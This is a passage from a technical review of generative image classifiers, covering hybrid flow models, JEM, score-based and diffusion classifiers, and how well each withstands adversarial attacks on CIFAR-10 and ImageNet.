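| Deep Bayes, GFZ and GFY | below 50% | – |
| ABS | 54% | – |
| Flow of Fetaya and colleagues | 56.8% | 84.0% |
| PixelCNN++ of Fetaya and colleagues | 25.5% | 85.8% |
| PixelCNN++ of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | 72.4% | – |
| FlowGMM | 88.4% | – |

But the argument shows only that likelihood training gives a model little reason to classify well, not that it prevents good classification. The two PixelCNN++ models differ by 47 points. Fetaya and colleagues let the label select one component of the distribution for each pixel, and other ways of feeding in the label may work better. FlowGMM may do well because its class means are fixed and about 78 standard deviations apart. Placing a code at the wrong mean would lower the log-likelihood by about 3,000 nats, so training heavily penalizes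 the network for ignoring the label.

Small errors in modeling texture can also overwhelm the difference between classes. If two class models' estimates of a photograph's negative log-likelihood are off by 1% in opposite directions, the comparison is off by about 215 bits. A difference of only 20 bits is enough to make a prediction nearly certain. Sharing one network between the classes helps because many of its errors then cancel. Diffusion classifiers address the problem by reweighting the loss.

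### What an attacker has to change

To flip a label that has a probability of 99.999%, an attacker has to shift the difference between two classes' log-likelihoods by 13.8 nats. That is 0.0045 nats per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas encoding each value takes about 2.4 nats. The total likelihood can therefore stay almost the same, so monitoring it is unlikely to reveal the attack. This helps explain how the boundary attack could fool the CIFAR-10 flows and their detector on every image.

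A small gap between classes does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Any classifier that gives a label a probability of 99.999% has a log-odds gap of about this size, whether it is robust or not. Robustness also depends on how quickly the gap changes when the pixels change:

distance to the nearest error ≈ gap / slope of the gap

If the difference between "frog" and "truck" depended only on the object's overall shape, it would change slowly with each pixel, and even a difference of 13.8 nats could withstand a large perturbation. If it depends on fine texture, a tiny perturbation could reverse it. The label term alone doesn't favor shape over texture, because both can produce the same confident prediction on clean images.

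Fetaya and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based modeling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". Their evidence is strongest for detection, which failed even for the model with 98% accuracy. Low accuracy was partly due to design and training, since adding a classification loss raised it considerably. One reason to hope for adversarial robustness was that a wrong label would produce a low likelihood, but the label changes the likelihood by too few bits for that. Only attacks on a generative classifier, or a proof about it, can settle whether the differences between its class likelihoods change slowly enough to resist attack.

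## Hybrid models trained for both likelihood and accuracy

Adding a classification loss made Fetaya and colleagues' flow model much more accurate on CIFAR-10. Other groups have designed models around a loss with two terms, one that rewards a good fit to the images and one that rewards correct labels. They hope to match a discriminative network's accuracy while keeping some of a generative model's robustness.

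### A linear classifier on top of a flow

The simplest design comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*. A Glow flow f turns the image into a code, and a linear classifier predicts the label from that code. Training maximizes

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

The first term is the usual classification objective, and the second is the flow's exact log-likelihood, with one Gaussian shared by all classes. As in Fetaya and colleagues' reweighted flow, the likelihood needs a small weight, around 1/D for an image with D pixel values.

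| Weight λ | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | SVHN accuracy | SVHN bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 81.80 | 95.7% | 15.40 |
| 0.01/D (MNIST), 0.1/D (SVHN) | 99.3% | 1.83 | 95.1% | 3.35 |
| 1/D | 97.8% | 1.26 | 94.8% | 2.40 |
| 10/D | 96.0% | 1.25 | 92.7% | 2.23 |

Giving the likelihood term a small weight in training barely reduces accuracy and greatly improves the model's fit to the input distribution. But the model doesn't choose a label by comparing class likelihoods, so an attacker who only wants to change the label can ignore the input density p(x). The density directly affects the output only through a rejection rule, which replaces the prediction with the overall class frequencies when p(x) is below a threshold.

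Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a lower λ makes the classifier more robust to changes in the input, whereas the usual argument for generative training is that it increases robustness. The determinant term in the likelihood rewards f for stretching space around real images. A flow that triples every distance gains log 3, or 1.1 nats, per pixel value from this term, although it loses some of that as the codes move away from the center of the Gaussian. It also triples the effect of a small pixel change on the code given to the classifier.

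Their main experiments use images from other datasets rather than adversarial examples. A model trained on SVHN's house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs clearly lower likelihoods. This is easier than the reverse test, since the same researchers had already found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The information-bottleneck flow

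IB-INN, which Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, gives each class its own Gaussian and applies Bayes' rule, so it is a generative classifier in the full sense. Its loss comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network's internal code Z should keep what predicts the label Y and drop everything else about the image X:

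minimize I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A flow drops nothing, which makes I(X, Z) infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add a very small amount of noise ε to each image, and the objective becomes

L = −log p(x + ε) − β log p(y|x + ε)

At β = 1, the two terms add up to −log p(x, y), the loss used in ordinary class-conditional likelihood training. Larger values of β put more weight on the label. On CIFAR-10, the best compromise was β = 3,072, the number of pixel values in an image.

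| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional likelihood (β = 1) | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| IB-INN, β = 3,072 | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 93.5% | – |

Plain likelihood training does badly because it pulls each code toward the mean of its own class without pushing it away from the means of other classes, so the class means move closer together.

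A bottleneck can improve a discriminative network's robustness by discarding most of the image. That argument does not apply to IB-INN, which discards only a trace of noise. Ardizzone and colleagues did not examine adversarial attacks, but at β = 3,072 their loss is almost identical to the one Fetaya and colleagues used for their reweighted flow (the relative weight of the label term differs by one part in 3,072). Attacks fooled that flow on nearly every CIFAR-10 image. IB-INN has a different architecture and is more accurate, but its loss is no reason to expect much more robustness. When Ardizzone and colleagues generated images of frogs, they got only frog-like textures, which suggests that the classifier recognizes frogs by texture, and small pixel changes can disturb texture.

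### Attacks on the ImageNet version

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled IB-INN up to ImageNet and attacked it. They rescaled β, so β = 1 no longer means plain likelihood training. On 200 test images, they ran a Carlini–Wagner attack toward a randomly chosen wrong class, then repeated it with an added term that pulled the image's log-likelihood toward the median of the training data. In the table, detection is the chance that the likelihood test ranks an attacked image as more unusual than a clean one.

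| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change per pixel, plain attack | Detection, plain attack | Detection, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 0.016 | 92% | 75% |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 0.014 | 77% | 37% |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 0.009 | 65% | 38% |
| Label term only | 76.3% | 0.007 | 56% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 0.008 | – | – |

The plain attack succeeded on every image. The comparison is still a useful ablation of the generative objective, because the IB-INN models share one architecture and none of them was trained on attacked images. Moving from the label term alone to β = 1 slightly more than doubles the size of the change an attacker needs and lowers accuracy by 9 points.

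Even that factor of two may be too high. Mackowiak and colleagues fixed the attack's balance between misclassification and distance at one value for all models instead of tuning it for each image. At β = 1, the model gave the attacked images the wrong label with nearly 100% confidence, although the attack required only a narrow lead for that label. The images may therefore lie well past the class boundary, and a better-tuned attack might succeed with smaller changes. The ResNet's average confidence on attacked images was only 67%. The more generative models were thus more confident in their errors, although they should have been less confident on unusual inputs.

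Evading the detector at β = 1 roughly doubled the required change again, to 0.031. The attack evaded it partly by lowering the contrast of the whole image, which raises the likelihood and so hides the effect of the added noise. At low β, the network's final features depended mostly on a patch of the image about 64 pixels wide, close to the narrowest its layers allow. This fits the earlier evidence that likelihood depends mainly on local detail.

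### Reading a classifier's outputs as an energy

The joint energy-based model, or JEM, needs no invertible network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from an ordinary classifier, which computes a score f_y(x), called a logit, for each class. They define

p(x, y) = exp( f_y(x) ) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp( f_y(x) ) / Z

where Z is a sum over all possible images that nobody can compute. An energy-based model gives probable inputs low energy, and here the energy of an image with a label is simply −f_y(x). Dividing the first line by the second cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax.

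JEM uses a degree of freedom that ordinary classifiers ignore, the constant that can be added to every logit without changing the class probabilities. With two classes, an image with logits (2, 0) and another with logits (12, 10) both have a 0.88 probability of belonging to the first class. Under JEM, the second image is also e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first.

The training loss is

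L = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

The first term is ordinary classification loss. The gradient of the second requires samples from the model, which the training program produces as follows:

1. Take an image from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples or, 5% of the time, start from random noise.
2. Move it for 20 steps in the direction that raises log Σ exp(f_y), adding a little noise at each step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
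3. Adjust the weights to raise log Σ exp(f_y) on real images and lower it on the sample.

As Grathwohl and colleagues note, JEM's training resembles adversarial training, which also uses gradients to find inputs that produce a strong response and then trains the network to respond less to them. But JEM's samples can end up anywhere in image space, while adversarial training searches for errors close to a real image.

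JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same network without the likelihood term. When the researchers trained the network on log p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Training was also unstable, and they regularly had to restart runs that diverged.

### JEM under two sets of attacks

Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM both as a plain classifier and with a refinement stage that runs one or ten sampling steps from the input before classification. Refinement is meant to move an attacked image back to a nearby, more probable one. They ran PGD with 20 restarts of 40 steps, passed gradients through the refinement and averaged over five random runs. They also used two gradient-free methods, the boundary attack and the Pointwise attack. Because of the computation required, they attacked only 300 images.

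Plain JEM was more robust than the same kind of network with standard training, and refinement helped further, but JEM was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes. An older energy-based model with only 49.1% clean accuracy was more robust than JEM to large L-infinity changes. PGD was more effective than the gradient-free attacks, which Grathwohl and colleagues took as evidence that the sampling steps had not hidden the gradients, but Deep Bayes had passed a similar check before Tramèr and colleagues broke it.

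Chen, Dong and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on JEM and other classifiers, using the same 512 CIFAR-10 images (*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, 2024). HybViT, another hybrid in the table, adds a diffusion model's training loss to a classification loss. The adversarially trained networks trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
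|---|---|---|---|
| HybViT | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |

JEM's 8.2% corresponds to about 42 images. As in the original tests, JEM ranks between standard and adversarial training, but at the usual limit it is far closer to standard training. Grathwohl and colleagues had described its robustness as considerable. The clean accuracy matches the figure they published for JEM as a classifier, so Chen and colleagues may have tested it without refinement. If so, their result is weak evidence about how much refinement helps against AutoAttack.

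Like JEM, HybViT maximizes log p(x) + log p(y|x) and takes the label from p(y|x) at test time, yet it has no measurable robustness. This suggests that the loss alone does not explain JEM's robustness. One possible reason for the difference is that JEM's likelihood term acts directly on the logits, whereas HybViT's denoising loss can improve without making the logits more stable.

Later work has mostly focused on making JEM easier to train. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the objective but changes the training procedure to improve accuracy, stability and speed. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), another variant replaces the sampling loop with an adversarially trained generator. The same paper reports that nearly all tests of these models have used images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats JEMs as generative classifiers in a study of how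 well models align with people.

### Training the generative part on attacked images

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) build the attack into the generative model itself. They train one detector h_k per class to separate images of class k from attacked images of all other classes:

minimize the average over other classes of [ max over δ within the limit of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + the average over class k of L(h_k(x), 1)

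The method is asymmetrical because PGD changes only the images from other classes. For the dog detector, it alters images of cats and trucks until they look as much like dogs as the limit on changes allows, and the detector learns to reject them. PGD acts as the generator does in a GAN. GAN theory implies that, without the limit, the altered images would come to follow the distribution of real dog images.

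Yin and colleagues then treat the output z_k of each detector as a negative energy, so that p(x, k) is proportional to exp(z_k(x)), and choose the class with the highest output. This is JEM's formula with ten separate networks. The system can reject an image if the highest output is too low. A second version, the integrated classifier, uses an ordinary network to label the image and the detector for that label only to accept or reject the image.

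They compared the generative classifier with the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at the same L-infinity limits. On MNIST, with training at 0.3 and attacks at 0.4, the older network mislabeled 94% of images, while the generative classifier kept some robustness. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar error rates under attack, with the older network's at 53% for 8/255 and 71% for 12/255. The comparison favors the generative classifier, because an attacked image that it rejects does not count as an error.

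The clearer difference was in the images the attacks produced. Changes that fooled the generative classifier contained more visible features of the target class. Starting from noise, the researchers could make images that the older network labeled with high confidence but people could hardly recognize. Images that produced high outputs from the new detectors clearly showed the intended object. JEM had shown the same tendency, with noise developing car-like parts when it was optimized for the model to classify it as a car.

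The paper's abstract claims a performance guarantee against attacks within a norm limit, but the evidence is empirical. The training objective bounds the detector's loss only if PGD finds the worst possible change, which it is not guaranteed to do. Yin and colleagues designed attacks for their own system. One used a single combined loss to fool the classifier and the detectors together, but it kept moving back and forth across the class boundary while the detectors still caught the image. They replaced that loss with one that targets the classifier first and then the detectors. This evaluation was more careful than most, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke the defense in 2020, one of thirteen in their review.

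### Separating the two sources of robustness

In asymmetrical adversarial training, the generative part depends on the attacks and can't be kept without them. With a perturbation limit of zero, each detector becomes an ordinary classifier that separates one class from the rest, and the link to GANs disappears. The closest comparison to an ablation is with Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained on attacks but has no generative interpretation. Since the two had similar errors on CIFAR-10, the generative part seems to have added little robust accuracy at the tested limits, even before the later break.

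By contrast, generative training without attacks close to real images produced JEM's 8.2% and the factor of two on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Yin and colleagues' PGD test. The attacks and architectures differ, so subtracting one figure from another would be misleading, but the gap is large enough to attribute most of the robustness of models that combine generative and adversarial training to the adversarial training.

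*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compares JEM with adversarial training and aims to balance accuracy, robustness and image generation. It describes energy training as lowering the energy of real images and raising it in low-density regions, where it places adversarial examples. JEM's own samples need not be close to real images, so including adversarial examples would cover the region near real images, which matters most to an attacker. But it would also make any gain harder to attribute to the generative objective. To measure that objective's contribution, researchers would have to train one architecture with the generative term alone, the adversarial term alone, and both, using the same attack budget and amount of data, and then attack all three versions adaptively.

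## Diffusion models as adversarially robust classifiers

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise. To classify an image with one, a program adds noise to the image, gives the model each possible label in turn, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks the label with which the model removes the noise best. Two groups built such classifiers for CIFAR-10. Attacks fooled one classifier on every image, while the other had 75.67% robust accuracy, higher than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

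### From denoising to class probabilities

A diffusion model has a fixed half and a learned half. The fixed half adds Gaussian noise to an image x in many small steps, typically 1,000, until only noise is left. A program can also jump straight to step t:

x_t = a_t x + s_t ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise. From the first step to the last, a_t falls from about 1 to about 0, and s_t rises from about 0 to about 1. A learned network ε_θ(x_t, t, y) takes the noisy image, the step and a class label, and predicts the noise. For example, if a pixel has value 0.5, the noise is −1, a_t = 0.8 and s_t = 0.6, then the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The correct prediction for this pixel is −1, so a prediction of −0.9 has a squared error of 0.01.

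Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the best possible prediction of the noise is the average of all the noise patterns that fit. A label narrows down the candidates. If the image shows a cat, the label "cat" should improve the prediction and the label "truck" should make it worse.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive a lower bound on the log-likelihood with three terms. One measures how much of the image survives the last noising step, and a suitable noise schedule makes it negligible. Another covers the final step back from a barely noisy image to a clean one. The third compares each denoising step of the network with the ideal step, which is easy to compute when the clean image is known. Both steps are Gaussians with the same spread, so the divergence between them depends only on the distance between their means, which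 is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. For a model that takes labels, the bound is

log p(x|y) ≥ C − E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

where the average runs over steps and noise draws, w_t is a weight for each step, and C is a small constant. The averaged error is called the diffusion loss.

This is an ELBO like that of a VAE, but the encoder is a fixed noising process, so an attacker can't make it produce a misleading code. But the denoising network is still an ordinary neural network, and its errors determine the label.

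Chen and colleagues use the bound in place of the log-likelihood. With equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(−L_y) / Σ_c exp(−L_c)

where L_y is the diffusion loss under label y. Suppose that a program tests three labels at three noise levels and gives each level a weight of 1. The squared errors below are invented, but they fall as the noise grows, as they do in practice, because a very noisy image consists almost entirely of the noise that the network has to predict.

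| Label | Error, low noise | Error, medium noise | Error, high noise | Average loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.49 |
| Dog | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.36 |
| Truck | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 0.15 |

The classifier answers "cat". As with VAEs, the label with the best bound may not be the most likely one. The probabilities also depend on the scale of the losses. The follow-up paper *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides each loss by the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, this shrinks a difference of 30.72 between two classes' losses to 0.01, which makes the classes look almost equally probable but doesn't change their order.

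### How much each noise level counts

The weights can change the predicted label. With weights of 10, 1 and 0.1 for low, medium and high noise, the average losses in the example become 21.04 for cat, 20.32 for dog and 22.63 for truck. The classifier now predicts "dog" with probability 0.63, because the weighting makes its small advantage at low noise outweigh its larger disadvantage at the other levels.

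Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out which weights different training losses imply. They describe the noise level by λ = log(a_t² / s_t²), which is large for nearly clean images, and write the losses as

½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε_θ − ε‖² dλ

The true ELBO has w(λ) = 1 at every level. The common noise-prediction loss, which averages the squared errors over the steps, weights the levels unequally. With the widely used "cosine" schedule, w(λ) is proportional to 2 / (e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2)). This weight is highest at λ = 0, where a_t and s_t are equal, and falls on both sides.

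If pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 of the brightness range gets one eighth of the maximum weight, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 gets about a sixty-fourth. The loss therefore mostly ignores how well the model captures the finest details of an image, which count fully toward the true likelihood.

Kingma and Gao also proved that if the weight never falls as the noise grows, the weighted loss equals the ELBO averaged over noisy copies of the image, up to a constant. A classifier with such weights would in effect pick the class that best explains the image after noise has hidden its finest details. The theorem doesn't cover the common noise-prediction loss, whose weight falls again at high noise, or the loss of EDM, the diffusion model that Chen and colleagues used.

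### A score-based classifier with no robustness

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, computed the likelihood itself instead of a bound. Lukas Schott had also led the work on ABS. Their network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and equals the predicted noise divided by −s_t. With the score, one can replace the random noising process by a deterministic path that carries each image x to a noise pattern x(T) and can be run backward. The path works like a normalizing flow with infinitely many tiny layers, and the change-of-variables formula becomes

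log p(x|y) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫ ∇·f_y(x(t), t) dt

where f_y gives the direction and speed of movement under label y, and its divergence ∇·f_y measures how fast nearby images spread apart. A numerical solver follows the path once for each label. The divergence is too expensive to compute exactly, so the program estimates it with random vectors, averaging 30 draws on clean images and 10 in the robustness tests.

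Training one model per class, as ABS does, was unstable and led to overfitting, because each model was trained on only a tenth of the data. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a single network that takes the label as an input, using the weights that maximize likelihood. It classified 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 95.42% of an ordinary WideResNet. It achieved 3.11 bits per dimension and beat every flow model from Fetaya and colleagues on both measures, without an added classification loss. A generative model can therefore classify photographs well without sacrificing likelihood, even though the label accounts for few of the bits.

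Despite its accuracy, the classifier was not robust. Zimmermann and colleagues ran PGD on 216 images, and the attack fooled the classifier on every one, both at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and at an L2 limit of 0.5. They computed gradients through the solver with the adjoint method and checked them against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. They used a random tenth of these images for the score-based classifier.

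| Model | Clean | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 76.24% | 75.71% |
| WideResNet | 95.42% | 74.42% | 80.21% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial augmentation | 94.93% | 92.17% | 92.53% |

The score-based classifier's small lead over WideResNet comes entirely from noise corruptions, the only kind its training covers. Blurring images raised their likelihood but lowered accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that smooth images get higher likelihoods.

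Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blending experiment of Fetaya and colleagues with 500 pairs of images. The likelihood was lower for the blends than for the two originals, as it should be, but the classifier was just as easy to fool. A high likelihood for blended photographs, one familiar explanation for the vulnerability, therefore doesn't apply here.

They suggest, but did not test, two other reasons why ABS did better on MNIST. First, the ABS score depends on Euclidean distance, which is a useful measure of similarity for digits but matches human perception poorly for photographs. Second, ABS describes an image with eight numbers, whereas the code in a score-based model is as large as the image.

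### The parts of the Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues began by working out what a perfect diffusion model would do. For a finite set of images, the network with the lowest possible loss compares the noisy image with every stored image of the given class. The score of class y is then

−E[ (a_t² / s_t²) ‖ Σ_i π_i (x − x_i) ‖² ]

where the x_i are the stored images of class y, and π_i is the probability that the noisy image came from x_i. This is a soft version of nearest-neighbor classification. AutoAttack didn't fool it on a single image at 8/255, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the idea that accurate density estimation makes a classifier robust.

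That conclusion is too favorable, because the stored set includes the test images. An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the stored set always contains the original, with its correct label, within that distance of the attacked image. The result shows that a classifier is hard to fool when it has memorized the test images and their labels, but it is little evidence about a model that has to generalize to new images.

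The real diffusion classifier kept 35.94% accuracy under the same attack. On attacked images its diffusion loss was much higher than that of the perfect model, so Chen and colleagues added a step that lowers the loss before classification. They call it likelihood maximization, and the full system the Robust Diffusion Classifier, or RDC. It labels an image as follows:

1. Pick a random noise level and a random noise pattern, and compute the gradient of the diffusion loss without any label.
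2. Combine this gradient with those of earlier rounds, and move the image in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 8/255 from its value in the image received.
4. After five rounds, compute the diffusion loss under every label and apply Bayes' rule.

The first three steps use the loss without a label because the correct label is unknown. The limit in step 3 keeps the program from turning the image into a member of another class. In a test on 100 images, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as this limit grew.

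With 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, step 4 would take 10,000 passes through the network. Chen and colleagues reduced this number by changing the last layer so that the network predicts the noise for all ten labels in one pass, a design they call multi-head diffusion. Trained in the usual way, this network generated images as well as the original but classified only 60% of test images correctly, because its predictions were almost the same for every label. Training it to match the original network's predictions for each label solved the problem.

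Going through all the noise levels in order, with one noise pattern each, makes the loss less random than drawing levels at random. More patterns per level did not improve the results, nor did using the same pattern for every label. Skipping levels saves time and hardly affects clean accuracy, but it lowers robust accuracy considerably.

The final system takes 1.43 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a method for cleaning attacked images, reports that the RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that method.

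### Robust accuracy and the contribution of each part

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on 512 CIFAR-10 images, which they also used to attack JEM. Besides attacks bounded in the two usual norms, they tried StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
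| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The RDC's lead of 4.77 points at 8/255 corresponds to about 24 of the 512 images. Each of the two figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is suggestive but not firm. The figure of 75.67% doesn't match a whole number of images out of 512, since 387 would be 75.59% and 388 would be 75.78%. The best adversarially trained network in the public catalogue has since come within half a point of the RDC, and it is more accurate on clean images.

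Adversarial training is weakest against types of perturbation it did not include, and the RDC does better there. It beats the L-infinity-trained network by 12 points under L2 and the L2-trained network by 22 points under L-infinity. The StAdv results need more caution because the attack did not change the diffusion classifier's accuracy from its level on clean images, and it may have been unable to optimize against this kind of model. Chen and colleagues report an average advantage of more than 30 points over earlier methods, but StAdv accounts for most of it. Averaged over the two norms alone, the RDC leads the L-infinity-trained network by 8.5 points.

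Chen and colleagues also tested different combinations of the parts. Likelihood maximization can use all the noise levels in each round or one random level, and either version can clean images for an ordinary network instead of for a diffusion classifier.

| Likelihood maximization | Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Diffusion | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| All levels per round | Ordinary network | 95.04% | 2.34% |
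| One random level per round | Ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| All levels per round | Diffusion | 93.16% | 73.24% |
| One random level per round | Diffusion | 88.18% | 80.07% |
| One random level per round | Diffusion, multi-head | 89.85% | 75.67% |

Comparing the first and fifth rows is the fairest way to measure the effect of likelihood maximization, since both use the original network. Likelihood maximization raises robust accuracy by 44 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. Switching to the multi-head network increases speed but lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points.

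Much of the gain doesn't require a generative classifier. An ordinary network behind the random version of likelihood maximization has a robust accuracy of 71.68%, only 4 points less than the final RDC. The version that uses all the noise levels gives an ordinary network almost no protection, yet it doubles the robust accuracy of the diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that it moves images to where the diffusion model works well, which helps a diffusion classifier more than an ordinary one. They think the random version has an extra effect because its randomness smooths out small regions of error. Randomness can also mask gradients, so this part of the system needs to be tested with the strongest attacks.

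Smaller tests on other datasets gave similar results. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, the RDC had 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, the RDC had 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network 56.64% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, a difference of four or five images.

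### The authors' own attacks

AutoAttack can attack the diffusion classifier directly, but computing exact gradients through likelihood maximization requires second derivatives, because likelihood maximization itself follows the gradient of the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on BPDA. They ran all five rounds forward but computed gradients as if the rounds left the image unchanged, and AutoAttack used these gradients to update the image.

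They could compute exact gradients only for a version with one round, because longer versions needed too much memory. That version's accuracy under attack was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images. The BPDA approximation is evidently good for one round, but its errors could add up over five rounds, and there is no exact five-round result to compare it with.

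DiffPure adds noise to an image, denoises it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its robust accuracy was previously measured at 71.29%, but Chen and colleagues reduced it to 44.53% with a stronger attack that computes exact gradients through the whole process and averages over its randomness.

They ran several checks for gradient masking on the RDC:

- They computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images. The diffusion classifier's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 98.48%. By their measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random.
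- The average size of the gradients was similar to that in adversarially trained networks, so the gradients had not vanished.
- On 64 images, averaging the gradient over one, five or ten random draws gave the same robust accuracy, 68.75%.
- An attack that also tried to keep the diffusion loss low, so that likelihood maximization would leave the image alone, was slightly weaker than BPDA and left 77.54%.

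These checks show that the attacker gets consistent gradients, but they don't rule out an attack with a better objective, the kind that broke deep Bayes.

Chen and colleagues tried a feature adversary, which aimed to match an image's class scores to those of a clean image from another class. The RDC's accuracy was 90.04% under this attack, slightly higher than its 89.85% on clean images. When the attack was combined with AutoAttack's usual losses, accuracy was 86.72%, well above the 75.67% under those losses alone. The attack therefore failed to match the scores, and its failure adds little evidence that the RDC is robust.

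The most persuasive check on the attacks was unplanned. Before settling on imitation, Chen and colleagues had trained the multi-head network with an ordinary classification loss. That version still computed labels from denoising errors and reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images, but its robust accuracy was 0%. Their attacks can evidently break a classifier of this form when it is vulnerable.

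### Why one classifier failed and the other held

The headline figures, 0% and 75.67%, are hard to compare because the two papers differ in so many ways. A more useful comparison leaves out likelihood maximization and sets the score-based classifier against the diffusion classifier alone. The score-based classifier gets 0% under both L-infinity and L2, while the diffusion classifier gets 35.94% and 76.95%, respectively. In both cases the attackers had gradients through the whole classifier, so weak gradients probably don't explain this part of the difference.

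Code size does not explain the robustness of diffusion classifiers either. Zimmermann and colleagues had suggested that a robust generative classifier may need a short code, but a diffusion classifier's codes are full-size noisy images.

The weight given to fine detail is a more promising candidate. Kingma and Gao show mathematically that the true likelihood counts all noise levels equally, while the common diffusion losses give less weight to the cleanest ones. The score-based classifier used the true likelihood, and likelihoods can change sharply when the input changes only slightly, as Pope and colleagues found with Glow. If the differences in likelihood between classes are as sensitive as the likelihood itself, a classifier that gives less weight to fine detail should be harder to fool, though this last step is conjecture. To test it, researchers could take one trained network, compute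 labels with both noise-level weightings, and attack both versions. Neither paper includes this experiment.

Added noise may also help by smoothing the class scores. Suppose a score contains a ripple, sin(20x), whose slope reaches 20. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the ripple by e⁻², which reduces its maximum slope to 2.7. A diffusion classifier averages over noise at every level, while the score-based classifier follows a single path from the image and adds noise of at most a fraction of a brightness level. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues proved that this averaging limits how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. But the guarantee covers L2 changes of only 0.156 on average, far less than an attack at 8/255 can make, so most of the measured robustness must have another source.

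Averaging over noisy copies of an image is not enough to make a classifier robust. The network trained with a classification loss did this too, and had no robustness. The proof assumes that the denoised images stay within the normal range of pixel values, but this network had lost the ability to denoise. Its diffusion loss was around 10, and the images it generated looked like noise. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that learning to denoise forces a network to use robust features. The score-based classifier is evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis, because its network also learned to denoise.

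Likelihood maximization accounts for the rest of the gap, at least under the attacks Chen and colleagues ran. Neither group tested its effect on the score-based classifier. The 44 points it adds also depend more on the strength of the attack than any other part of the result. BPDA does not account for how the five rounds change the image's gradient, and the random choice of noise levels gives the attacker a different classifier each time. An attack with exact gradients through all five rounds, averaged over many random draws, would show how much of the rise from 35.94% is real.

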